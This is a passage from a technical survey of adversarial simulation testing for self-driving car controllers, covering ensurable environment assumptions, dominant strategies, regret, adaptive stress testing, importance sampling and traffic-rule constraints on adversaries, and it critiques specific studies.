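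The same trap could arise in a driving test. Suppose testers assume that the car behind the ego always keeps a gap of two seconds, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s. The ego then changes lanes and pulls in 10 metres in front of another car, which makes the assumption false although the other driver has done nothing. If the cars collide, the test program discards the run as inadmissible, and the engineers never learn about the dangerous lane change.

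Brenguier avoids this problem by requiring assumptions to be ensurable. After any sequence of moves that leaves the assumption possible to satisfy, the environment must have a strategy that satisfies it against every controller. For the usual class of specifications, Brenguier proves that the ensurable assumptions are exactly those that don't restrict the controller's choice of strategy.

The two-second rule fails this test because the ego can break it with one lane change. Testers could instead require the driver behind to brake at 2 m/s² or more whenever the gap is under two seconds, until the gap is restored or the driver's car has stopped. The driver can follow this rule whatever the ego does. The collision after the lane change is then admissible, and it counts against the ego if a better controller would have stayed in its lane.

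Assumptions that mention only the environment's own moves are even simpler. One example is the minimum and maximum speed that Qin and colleagues set for the lead car in their highway test. Brenguier shows that every such assumption is ensurable as long as at least one behaviour satisfies it. However, these assumptions cannot express a rule like "brake when the ego is close", so they suit an adversary with a fixed range of speeds better than one that is supposed to drive considerately. Ensurability also does not determine what the ego should do once the environment breaks the assumption without being forced to.

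### Comparing the ego with the best achievable result

Testers can also leave the environment unrestricted and change how they judge the ego. Damm and Finkbeiner proposed a standard for this in 2011. Damm, Finkbeiner and Rakow motivate it in *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor* (2016) with the example of unexpected ice on the road. No stability control can guarantee safety on ice if the car is already close to its limits, so no car has a winning strategy, but some cars still handle ice better than others.

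The standard is remorse-free dominance. A strategy s is dominant if the following holds for every other strategy t and every sequence w of environment moves:

if t meets the specification on w, then s meets it on w too

A dominant strategy may fail, but only where every other strategy would also have failed. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (2022) gives an example in which two programs must each send a message at some point. A program that sends its own message has a dominant strategy. If the other program never sends its message, the joint requirement fails, but the first program could not have prevented this.

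Dominance ranks keeping a distance above tailgating without banning any of the lead car's moves. Whatever fixed sequence the lead car follows, an ego that always widens the gap is at least as far back at every moment as a tailgater. It therefore survives every sequence the tailgater survives, plus some others, such as steady braking. However, the definition compares strategies only on fixed sequences. A lead car that reacts to the ego, reversing only when the ego keeps its distance, would hit the careful ego but not the tailgater.

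The branch example has no dominant strategy, since steering left fails exactly where steering right succeeds. Damm and colleagues describe a more ordinary case. The ego is driving beside another car on a highway and has to get past it to reach the exit. Whether the ego speeds up or slows down, the other car may do the same.

One proposal is to give the ego information about the other car's plans. If the other car announces that it is about to slow down, the ego can safely accelerate. The proposed algorithm computes the least information the ego needs in advance, and in general this doesn't require forbidding the other car any course of action. The same idea fixes the branch example. If the pedestrian has to choose a side while the ego can still steer, the test becomes winnable, even though the pedestrian may still step either way.

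Brenguier cites a theorem by Damm and Finkbeiner that a dominant strategy exists exactly when there is a single weakest assumption about the environment's own moves. So when testers face several competing assumptions of that kind, as they do with the branch, they can't avoid choosing among them by looking for a dominant strategy instead.

Some controllers are still at fault even when no controller can avoid a crash against every pedestrian. An ego vehicle that drives straight into the branch crashes whatever the pedestrian does, whereas steering left avoids a crash when the pedestrian steps right. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against some. Many authors call such strategies "admissible", a term unrelated to admissible behaviour of the environment. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) notes that every dominant strategy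 is admissible but not the other way round. For example, steering left and steering right are both best-effort, but neither is dominant.

Engineers lose nothing by aiming for a best-effort strategy. According to *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), if a winning strategy exists, every dominant strategy wins, and if a dominant strategy exists, every best-effort strategy is dominant. All three kinds of strategy are equally hard to compute in the worst case, with the same doubly exponential growth as before.

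A related measure, regret, also shows how much better the ego could have done. This is the quantity behind the maze builder of Dennis and colleagues:

regret = score of the best policy in this environment − score of the ego

Since nobody knows the best policy, Dennis and colleagues use the second agent in the maze in its place. They estimate regret by subtracting the first agent's average score over several runs from the second agent's best score. This estimate can be too low or too high. If both agents have the same weakness, both fail, and the estimate is zero even though the first agent has a real fault. If both agents succeed in half of their runs, the estimate is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 (counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0), although they are equally good.

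Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible. First, the scores for success and failure must be far apart, for example 90 to 100 for a success and 0 to 10 for a failure. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The branch doesn't meet the second condition. If a safe passage scores 1 and a crash scores 0, an ego that always steers to the same side has a regret of 1 when the pedestrian steps to that side. An ego that tosses a coin has an average regret of 0.5 whichever way the pedestrian steps, and no controller has a lower worst case. An adversary rewarded for regret would therefore keep returning to the branch, where the engineers have nothing left to fix.

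## Restricting the adversary to likely behaviour

A driving simulator is too large for methods that compute an assumption from a graph, so many testers use statistics instead. They steer the adversary towards what road users usually do and treat rarer manoeuvres as less acceptable. Drivers almost never reverse down a highway, so testers can exclude the reversing lead car without writing a rule against it.

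### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most probable failure. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to cars. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the problem as follows:

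maximise P(s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, a_t is the environment's action at that step, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. An ordinary falsification program stops once it finds a run with a negative robustness value, whereas this one keeps searching for the failure that is most probable under its model of road users.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. Koren and colleagues use this one:

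- 0 when the run reaches a failure
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian) when the run ends without one
- −log(1 + M) at every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the average action, in standard deviations. If the parts of the action vary independently,

M = √( Σ (a_i − μ_i)² / σ_i² )

where a_i is one part of the action, μ_i its average and σ_i² its variance. The model pedestrian holds course on average, so the averages are zero. The variance is 0.1 for acceleration in the walking direction and 0.01 for acceleration sideways. Speeding up by 0.5 m/s² gives M = 1.6 and a penalty of 0.95, while swerving by the same amount gives M = 5 and a penalty of 1.8.

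The penalty for ending without a failure is so large that any crash beats no crash. Even a pedestrian with M = 100 at each of 100 steps would incur a total penalty of only about 460. The program therefore ranks crashes by probability but rules none out. The model is a Gaussian (bell curve), which gives every acceleration some probability, so if the ego avoids hitting all sensible pedestrians, the program will look for a crash with an absurd one.

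The ranking is also rough, because the reward does not reproduce a Gaussian model, in which the logarithm of the probability falls with the square of M. Suppose one pedestrian deviates slightly at ten steps (M = 1 each time) and another lurches once (M = 10) but otherwise holds course. The total penalty is 6.9 for the ten small deviations and 2.4 for the lurch, so the lurch ranks higher, although the small deviations are more than 10¹⁹ times as probable under the Gaussian model. Koren and Kochenderfer later dropped the logarithm from the reward, which makes the two penalties equal, but the Gaussian model still implies a much larger penalty for the lurch.

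### The crosswalk experiment

Koren and colleagues tested a car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph on an otherwise empty road. The car treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as a vehicle to stop behind, and it ignores anyone who hasn't stepped off the kerb. They knew this design was unsafe and wanted to see whether a search program would exploit it. At each step, the program sets the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds.

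They compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the actions. A reward closer to zero means a more probable crash:

| Set-up | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
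|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found a more probable crash than tree search every time. Tree search's lower rewards are partly due to small measurement errors that it failed to remove, but without those errors its rewards would still be only −71, −15 and −104.

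The claim about speed is weaker. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but in the second set-up it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average number of steps in one tree search by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. In the second set-up, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a crash, while deep learning took 800,000. In the other two set-ups, deep learning took fewer steps than even a single tree search.

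The method works best in the second set-up. The pedestrian keeps walking, so the penalty is only 1.7, and the car reacts too late because it waits until the pedestrian steps onto the road. Engineers can fix this by making the car look for pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two set-ups the pedestrian turns towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian.

### Traffic models built from recordings

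The Gaussian pedestrian is a guess about how people walk, whereas Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) based their simulated drivers on recorded behaviour in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They used more than 186 million data points from highway driving, recorded by instrumented cars in Michigan. For each traffic situation, such as following 30 metres behind a car at the same speed, they calculated how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The simulated cars pick a manoeuvre every second with the same frequencies. Over about 20,000 simulated kilometres, their speeds and gaps closely matched the recorded ones.

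In such traffic a decent ego hardly ever crashes, so testing takes very long. Feng and colleagues speed it up by making one car at a time adversarial:

1. For each manoeuvre open to each nearby car, the program multiplies the probability that a driver would choose it by the probability that the ego would then crash. The ego's reactions are unknown in advance, so the program estimates the second number with a stand-in driver model.
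2. The car with the highest total becomes the adversary for that second. If every total is zero, all cars drive normally.
3. With probability ε, the adversary picks its manoeuvre with the natural frequencies. Otherwise it picks in proportion to the products from step 1.

The product is zero both for a dangerous manoeuvre that no recorded driver performed and for a common but harmless one. This leaves the adversary with manoeuvres that drivers do perform and that might cause a crash. In the experiments, the program interfered with fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the ego vehicle.

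### Why a crash rate needs probabilities

Suppose drivers in some situation cut in once in 1,000 times, the ego crashes in half of these cases, and nothing else is dangerous. The true crash rate is 0.0005. With ε = 0.5, the adversary cuts in about half the time and the ego crashes in about a quarter of the tests. To correct for this, testers multiply each crash by a weight:

weight = natural probability / probability in the test = 0.001 / 0.5005 ≈ 0.002

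A quarter times 0.002 gives 0.0005 again. If the program interferes several times in one run, the weights multiply. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. It needs far fewer tests because they produce crashes often enough to measure. For one of their two test drivers, Feng and colleagues needed 87,400 tests of 400 metres each instead of 43.9 million. For the other, they needed about 6,000 times fewer tests than in natural traffic.

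In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control when other cars act adversarially. Most moments of driving are harmless and contain no information about crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data. In a trial where the network only had to cause crashes, they removed 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all of them failed to learn the task. They report that testing with this method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. The highest figures come from a real car that drove on test tracks among simulated vehicles. On the urban track, 117 tests were enough to estimate its crash rate to within about 30%, compared with about 21 million in natural traffic.

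The same work shows how misleading an unweighted crash count would be. In one simulation, the ego crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests against the adversarial traffic, but in only 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic. At 400 metres a test, that is one crash every 125 kilometres instead of one every 2.5 million kilometres. Raw counts can't reliably rank two egos either. If one handles a common manoeuvre badly and the other a rare one, they may crash equally often in the test but at very different rates on the road.

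A crash rate also has to include crashes that the ego could not have prevented. The five crash types that Feng and colleagues counted in 2021 include another car hitting the ego from behind and another car swerving into its side. Passengers and insurers want these in the total, but an engineer looking for a bug has to filter them out first.

### Rewarding the adversary for driving well

Some researchers reward the adversary for ordinary driving instead of using a traffic model. In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella begin with an adversary that is a copy of the ego and drives ahead of it on a two-lane highway. The adversary's reward is the sum of a reward for driving well (fast and in the right-hand lane) and a reward for closing in on the ego and hitting it. Wild behaviour reduces the first reward, which should discourage crashes that the ego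 cannot avoid.

Doreste and colleagues' adversary caused a crash in 95% of tests, compared with 39% for one that moved at random. When they trained the ego further against this adversary, the crashes stopped. Some controller can therefore survive it, whereas none could survive the reversing car. But this may not be due to the driving reward. The simulator keeps both cars at 20 m/s or more, so the retrained ego avoids crashing by slowing to 20 m/s, where it can never catch up with the car ahead. This speed floor works like the minimum speed that Qin and colleagues set for their lead car. Doreste and colleagues compare their adversary only with a random one, so their results don't show how much the driving reward added. They also admit that real drivers may rarely behave like this adversary, and that having to drive slowly to avoid it is a substantial drawback.

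Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, let the tester set the balance with an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees. The main part of the adversary's reward is

sin α × (reward for disrupting the ego) + cos α × (reward for efficient driving)

with further terms for collisions and for leaving the road. At the lowest of their five levels, α is 9 degrees, so disruption has a weight of 0.16 and efficiency 0.99. At the highest level the weights are the other way round. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* describes a similar setting called a difficulty factor.

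Guo and colleagues tried three driving programs at an intersection without traffic lights. The table gives the percentage of tests that each completed:

| Ego | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98 | 100 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 62 | 46 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network with memory | 70 | 76 | 66 | 0 | 2 |

Levels 4 and 5 don't distinguish the three programs, because almost every test ends in failure. The crashes may still have been avoidable. At level 5 the adversary nearly stops in the ego's path, and all three programs may share a weakness that a careful driver wouldn't have.

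The lower levels do separate the programs. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network with memory is the most robust, but the rule-based program completed more tests at each of the first three levels. The scale also changes abruptly after level 2, because the adversary loses a point for a collision at levels 1 and 2 but gains one from level 3 upwards. Levels are not comparable across roads either, as the rule-based program completed 84% of tests at level 5 when the task was merging onto a highway.

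### Likely, permitted and avoidable

All these methods try to make the adversary behave plausibly, but plausible behaviour can mean different things. A manoeuvre is likely if people often perform it and permitted if the traffic rules allow it. A crash is avoidable if the ego could have prevented it. Any of these can hold without the others:

| Encounter | Likely? | Permitted? | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
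| A driver looking at a phone rolls into the back of the ego, which is waiting in a queue at a red light | yes | no | no |
| On a fast road, the driver ahead brakes as hard as possible for a deer while the ego follows two seconds behind | no | yes | yes |
| A car approaches on the wrong side of an empty road, in plain view for ten seconds | no | no | yes |

The driver with the phone is a problem for adaptive stress testing. Suppose the crash involving this driver has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per trip, and a crash caused by a fault in the ego's braking has a probability of 1 in 10 million. The search program returns the first because it is more probable. Engineers can't fix its cause, so the next search may well return it again and miss the braking fault. Feng and colleagues' traffic produces several types of crash and is more likely to include one caused by the braking fault, but somebody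 still has to recognise it among the others.

The deer example has the opposite problem. Hard braking on a fast road is so rare that the search ranks it low, but Koren and Kochenderfer point out that even unlikely collisions matter when a fleet drives enough miles. If a driver ahead brakes like this once every 10 million kilometres, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 20,000 kilometres a year will encounter it about 20 times a year. Testers whose probability cutoff excludes such braking would not learn whether their car can handle it.

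Any such cut-off also depends on how long a run lasts. If a driver makes a choice every second and always does what nine out of ten drivers would do, a one-minute run has a probability of 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. A short run with one violent swerve can be more probable than that.

### When the model is wrong about rare events

A traffic model is least reliable in the rare extremes where most crashes happen, because the recordings contain few examples of them. Feng and colleagues used only data from dry roads in daylight at speeds between 20 and 40 m/s, and their simulated drivers never brake harder than 4 m/s², about half as hard as a car can brake on dry asphalt.

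Suppose the ego follows 40 metres behind another car, both at 30 m/s. It reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 30 + 75 = 105 metres to stop. If the lead car brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 112.5 metres and the ego stops well clear. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², it travels only about 56 metres, so the ego has about 96 metres to stop in and hits it. An ego that kept a gap of 50 metres would have stopped just in time, so this is an avoidable crash that a test ought to reveal. But it has a probability of zero in the traffic model. More tests won't help, because importance sampling reproduces the model's crash rate, including its mistakes.

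The model can also give the wrong probability for a sequence of manoeuvres. Each simulated driver chooses a new manoeuvre every second, based on the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. If a driver fails to react in 1% of seconds, and each second is independent, the chance of three such seconds in a row is one in a million. But a driver who looks at a phone is usually distracted for several seconds, so the real probability could be thousands of times higher. The recorded positions and speeds capture some of this effect, because drivers who have come dangerously close to another car are more often distracted, but they probably don't capture all of it.

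Later work tries to correct the tails with accident statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) estimates an ego vehicle's crash rate much as Feng and colleagues do, and reports that its simulated traffic has realistic crash rates and crash types. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that recordings alone may not achieve this because they contain so few dangerous events. Its method gives each simulated driver a probability of making various human errors, and adjusts these probabilities until the simulated crash types occur about as often as the observed ones. Each adjustment assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to the error's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the method adjusts in several rounds. *TeraSim* (2025),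 a simulation system for finding unsafe events, also matches its accident rate to real-world statistics.

Such calibration clearly improves crash-rate estimates. But accident statistics mostly describe human drivers crashing into each other, and different mixtures of errors can produce the same totals. An ego vehicle that brakes sharply for shadows depends far more than a human driver does on the drivers behind it paying attention. If the model produces the right number of crashes but has too few inattentive drivers, that vehicle will look safer than it is.

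## Requiring other road users to obey traffic rules

Testers can also limit other drivers to behavior that traffic rules allow, regardless of how likely it is. A driver may then brake hard for a deer, however rarely that happens, but may not reverse down the highway. Testers don't need traffic recordings for this, but they do need precise rules and a way to make the adversary follow them.

Qin and colleagues give each adversary a constraint φ, written in STL like the ego's specification ψ. The search program then looks for adversary policies that produce runs in which

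every adversary satisfies its own φ, and the ego violates ψ

Such constraints can set a fixed range, like that of a throttle pedal, but they can also refer to other cars and to traffic lights, as in "never be in the intersection while the light is red".

### Ranking the rules

The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, so the constraints have to affect its reward. Qin and colleagues rank its rules from most to least important. The adversary gets nothing during the run and a single reward at the end:

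- If it kept all its rules, the reward is the amount by which the ego violated its specification. This is the ego's robustness value with the sign flipped, so the adversary loses points when the ego passes.
- If it broke any rule, the reward is −M × ρ_max. To find M, take the most important rule it broke and count that rule and all those ranked below it. ρ_max is a cap on robustness values, which always lie between −ρ_max and ρ_max.

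The paper gives the penalty as −M × ρ_min, where ρ_min is −ρ_max. The two minus signs cancel, so the adversary would get the most reward by breaking its most important rule. The proof that follows requires a negative penalty. In the earlier version of the paper, Qin and colleagues state that ρ_min is greater than zero, which gives the intended sign but contradicts the rest of the definition.

Suppose the cap is 10 and the adversary has three rules, in this order: never drive backwards, never run a red light, stay below the speed limit.

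| Run | Rules broken | M | What happens to the ego | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | – | violates its specification by 0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | none | – | passes with 3 to spare | −3 |
| C | speed limit | 1 | violates its specification by 6 | −10 |
| D | red light | 2 | violates its specification by 6 | −20 |
| E | driving backwards | 3 | violates its specification by 6 | −30 |
| F | driving backwards, speed limit | 3 | violates its specification by 6 | −30 |

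The adversary in run C causes a serious violation but receives less reward than the one in run B, which achieves nothing. With a weighted sum like the one Guo and colleagues use, a large enough reward for disruption can make up for bad driving. Ranked rules prevent this, and they also prevent the adversary from making up for breaking an important rule by keeping several minor ones.

The penalty does not depend on how badly the adversary broke a rule. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 km/h is penalized as heavily as exceeding it by 50, so the reward does not improve as a learning adversary gets closer to legal driving. The adversary must also learn which of its many moves caused the penalty, since the only reward comes at the end.

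The proof concerns the order of the rewards and doesn't guarantee that a trained adversary obeys the traffic rules, because training may stop before the adversary has learned to. In one of the lane-change runs that Qin and colleagues illustrate, the adversary breaks the traffic rules and hits the ego vehicle. In another, it causes a crash while obeying the rules.

### Three driving tests

Qin and colleagues tried the method on three tests in the CARLA simulator:

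| Test | Ego's specification | Adversary's rules | Adversary's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | stay at least 4.7 m from the lead car | drive at a speed between 0.1 and the speed limit | 54.8% or 55.8%, depending on the learning algorithm |
| Lane change | keep a safe distance from the merging car | be ahead of the ego by more than the safe distance | 71% after 106 runs, 75.8% after 371 |
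| Yellow light | not be in the intersection on red | don't reverse, don't run the red light | about 60% after 162 runs, 64% after 247 |

The minimum speed in the first test prevents the lead car from reversing, and the rule in the second test prevents the sideways crash. Qin and colleagues don't name a trivial failure that the yellow-light rules prevent. An ego vehicle that detects the light can stop for it even if the car ahead drives through on red, so the red-light rule probably just keeps the adversary realistic.

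Two of the printed formulas don't match the rules in the text. The lane-change rule is supposed to keep the adversary ahead whenever it merges, but the formula is only

d_long > d_safe

where d_long is the distance between the cars along the road. Without a G in front, the formula applies only at the start of the run. An adversary could start ahead, drop back until it is beside the ego, and then swerve. In the yellow-light test, the rule against reversing appears as an upper speed limit, which a reversing car satisfies. The experiments may well have enforced the intended rules, but an engineer who copied the lane-change formula would let the sideways crash back in.

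The yellow-light test seems to have found a real fault. The light turns red after two seconds, and until then the ego either cruises behind the adversary or brakes as hard as it can. To decide, it compares its distance from the light with

v_ego × (time until red) + ½ × a × (time until red)²

plus a margin for the intersection. Here a is the ego's acceleration under full braking, a negative number. Qin and colleagues describe the result as the distance the ego needs to stop. In fact it is the distance a braking car covers before the light changes, and it shrinks to zero as the change approaches.

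Suppose the ego drives at 15 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s², and starts 45 metres from the light. One second before red, the formula gives 12 metres. The ego is 30 metres away, so it keeps cruising. When the light turns red, the ego is 15 metres away and needs almost 19 metres to stop, so it comes to rest inside the intersection. Braking within the first 1.7 seconds would have prevented this. Qin and colleagues report the same pattern: the adversary clears the intersection on yellow, and the ego follows and brakes too late.

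### What the success rates leave open

The yellow-light failure is fairly easy to judge because the ego could have stopped. For the other two tests, Qin and colleagues don't prove that some controller could pass against every adversary that obeys the rules, and they don't try a better controller. The success rate of about 55% therefore doesn't show whether a more cautious controller would have passed all the runs in which the cruise controller failed, or whether no controller could have passed them, which would leave engineers with nothing to repair.

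The runs in which the adversary failed are also hard to interpret. The ego may have driven well, or the adversary may not have learned enough to make it fail. The rates for the lane change and the yellow light appear to come from training, when the adversary still makes some random moves to explore. They also rose slowly as training went on. The lane-change adversary needed 2.5 hours to reach 71% and another seven hours to gain fewer than five percentage points.

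Qin and colleagues suggest that designers could also use a trained adversary to find the situations in which the ego is most vulnerable, because the adversary learns to rate each starting position by the reward it expects from there. To check these ratings in the car-following test, the researchers compared a start that had led to a failure with others. Failures also occurred in 1,192 of the 1,225 starts with the most similar ratings, compared with 1,565 of 3,571 starts with a wider range of ratings. The ratings therefore predict failures well, but starts that nearly always end in failure may also be ones from which no controller can succeed.

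In the lane-change test, the rule almost certainly still allows some trivial failures. Suppose the safe distance is again 4.7 metres between front bumpers. The adversary may then pull in when it is 5 metres ahead, leaving a gap of 46 centimetres between the cars, and brake at 6 m/s². The cars touch after 0.4 seconds, before an ego with a half-second reaction time begins to brake.

A tester who notices a trivial failure caused by another vehicle cutting in too closely can add a rule against it and then look for the next trivial failure. The algorithm of Alur and colleagues also adds assumptions one at a time, but it can check whether the specification has become realizable. A tester with only a driving simulator cannot check this and may stop adding rules too early.

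### An adversary that must stay safe itself

One general rule can sometimes replace several specific ones. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, require the adversary to cause a crash among other cars without getting into danger itself. It drives ahead of several victim cars, and a run counts as a success if it satisfies

G(φ₀) and F(not φ₁ or not φ₂ or …)

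Here φ₀ requires more than a safe distance between the adversary and the first victim, φ₁ requires the same between the first and second victims, and so on. The adversary must always stay more than a safe distance from the first victim, which is behind it, but at some point two victims must come too close to each other.

Requiring other road users to obey traffic rules excludes the reversing car without mentioning reversing, because a lead car that backs into the first victim breaks its own rule. It also provides some evidence that a crash was avoidable, since the first victim faced the same adversary and kept its distance. But if each car brakes a little later and harder than the one ahead, it may be too late for the last car to stop by the time it can react. Engineers can still learn from such a pile-up if all the victims run the same software, because the late braking by the cars ahead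 is then also a fault of that software.

An adversary that keeps itself safe can still break traffic rules. On a highway with several lanes, it could swerve, make two victims collide and drive away unharmed. Chang and colleagues measure how long the adversary spends outside its lane, as one sign of unrealistic driving, but their specification doesn't forbid leaving the lane. In the multi-lane test, their learning adversary found about 155 counterexamples in 1,000 samples, compared with 118 for a simpler sampling method. In a single lane, the simpler method found about 528, compared with 104 for the learning adversary. The counts include every crash among the victims, whether or not a better driver could have avoided it.

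### Discarding runs that break the rules

An adversary that learns from penalties can still break a rule. *KG-ASG* is stricter and discards any planned path that breaks one. The program starts from nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo recorded and turns one to three of the cars into adversaries. It considers 32 possible paths for each adversary and keeps only those that pass checks on the road layout, traffic signals, speed and acceleration, and distance from other cars.

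The paper includes an experiment with the checks switched on and off. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the adversary hit the ego, and in which the generated driving broke various limits:

| Checks in force | Hits the ego | Excessive acceleration | Leaves the road | Signal violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 58.8 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Traffic rules | 92.6 | 89.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
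| Physical limits | 84.4 | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Both | 92.4 | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Traffic rules lowered the adversary's success rate by less than four percentage points but made excessive acceleration more common, so an adversary that obeys them can still drive in a way that few real cars could. The last two rows are puzzling because an extra check should never make it easier to hit the ego vehicle, and a filter that discards excessive acceleration shouldn't leave it in 13% of the scenes.

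The ego in this experiment replays a recorded path and cannot react, so the high success rates reveal little about driving ability. Against three egos that could react, the adversary succeeded in 39% to 47% of scenes. The program then got up to five more attempts at each scene, adapting to how the ego had escaped. It delayed the danger if the ego had braked early, to leave less room for braking, and blocked the ego's path more tightly if it had steered away. Success rose to between 52% and 55%.

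In *KG-ASG*, up to two supporting cars help the main adversary by reducing the ego's room to escape, though they may not touch it. This can make an avoidable crash unavoidable, because the cars can together leave the ego no way out even if each one obeys every rule. *KG-ASG* describes the resulting collisions as attributable, meaning only that one identifiable car caused each collision. The method doesn't test whether a competent driver in the ego's place would have avoided it.

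### Rules for objects that don't move

Roadside objects can't trap the ego vehicle if they stay off the road. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) test driving software by rearranging bins, benches and trees. Their program, TrashFuzz, follows 12 placement rules drawn from Singapore's official guidelines and the advice of waste companies. One rule requires fixed objects to stand more than 0.6 metres from a road with two or more lanes.

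These rules exclude most random arrangements of objects. When Sun and colleagues scattered seven objects in the area ahead of the car, only 1.6% of 10,000 layouts satisfied all the rules. With a single object, 56% did. TrashFuzz therefore changes one object at a time, discards any change that breaks a rule, and continues from the change that affected the robustness value most.

In this test, traffic law serves instead as the ego's specification. The ego ran Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and Sun and colleagues checked its driving against 24 Chinese traffic laws written in STL. Apollo broke 15 of them, compared with 14 under LawBreaker, an earlier tool that controls other cars and pedestrians. In most of TrashFuzz's cases, Apollo hesitated or failed to drive on, for instance because it mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited. In one case, an arrangement of bins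 disrupted its traffic-light detection, and it mistook a red light for green.

These failures are much easier to interpret than a collision with a swerving car. Human drivers pass bins on the pavement every day and still stop at red lights, so a controller could almost certainly do the same. But some violations occurred even without the objects. Sun and colleagues split the 24 laws into 82 ways of breaking them, and Apollo committed about 20 of these violations with seven objects at the roadside and 7 with none.

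### Traffic made of copies of the ego

In DoppelTest, a test generator from 2023, every car runs the driving software under test, so the other cars don't need a separate set of rules. Sun and colleagues list it among the tools that use genetic algorithms, which produce new tests from the most successful earlier ones.

If two cars driven by the same software collide, engineers don't have to decide which car was to blame, and they can't dismiss the other driver as unreasonable without criticising their own product. Such crashes are also more likely to be avoidable because a copy of the ego, unlike the pedestrian in the branch example, isn't trying to hit anyone. Some may still be unavoidable, for example if the program starts two fast cars too close together.

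This method's weakness is that the ego never meets a driver with different habits. If the software never brakes hard on an open road, no copy will do so in front of another, and the test won't reveal that the ego follows too closely. Two copies may also avoid colliding because they share a mistake, such as driving through every late yellow light.

### Turning traffic law into formulas

Much of traffic law isn't precise enough for a search program. German road traffic regulations forbid drivers to brake hard in front of others without a compelling reason, and California's vehicle code forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". A tester could express the German rule as

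G(braking > b → obstacle within D metres ahead)

but would have to choose b and D. With b at 4 m/s², an adversary that brakes at 5 m/s² on an empty road breaks the rule, so the crash doesn't count against the ego. With b at 6 m/s², the same crash does count. The choice matters a great deal because a search program tends to push the adversary right up to whatever limit it has. A court can consider the circumstances of each case, whereas the tester has to fix one number in advance for all of them.

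The speed rule in Qin and colleagues' car-following test is looser than German law in some ways and stricter in others. It lets the lead car brake hard for no reason, but its minimum speed of 0.1 prevents the car from stopping, even in a traffic jam. It also needs a speed limit, which parts of the autobahn don't have.

Traffic rules also differ between countries. Drivers may turn right on red after stopping in most of the United States, but in most of Europe they need a special sign or signal. An adversary that makes this turn without one is therefore admissible only in the American tests, and a company that operates in both places needs two sets of rules and possibly two sets of results. Sun and colleagues combine placement rules from Singapore, which drives on the left, with traffic laws from China, which drives on the right. Mixing the two probably does little harm in a test with bins,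 but it would be a serious mistake with an adversary that overtakes.

Some laws are precise but still hard to test. Sun and colleagues had to leave out a ban on U-turns at railway crossings, on steep slopes and in tunnels because the simulators' maps didn't contain such places.

Even a perfect translation of the law wouldn't make every failure informative, because traffic law doesn't guarantee that a careful driver can always avoid a crash. Suppose the ego is driving at 30 m/s with traffic on both sides when another car pulls in 20 metres ahead at the same speed. At that moment a deer runs onto the road, and the other driver brakes at 6 m/s². The ego brakes just as hard, but only after a reaction time of one second. Both cars need the same distance to brake to a stop, but the ego first travels 30 metres while reacting, which is 10 more than the gap, so it hits the car ahead.

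Braking for the deer was lawful, and judges might disagree about whether 20 metres was enough room to pull in. The ego vehicle could have ruled out the crash only by keeping well back from every car in the neighbouring lanes. To exclude such encounters, a rule would have to combine distance, speed, braking and reaction time in one condition, which traffic codes rarely do.

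## Bounding braking, acceleration and reaction time

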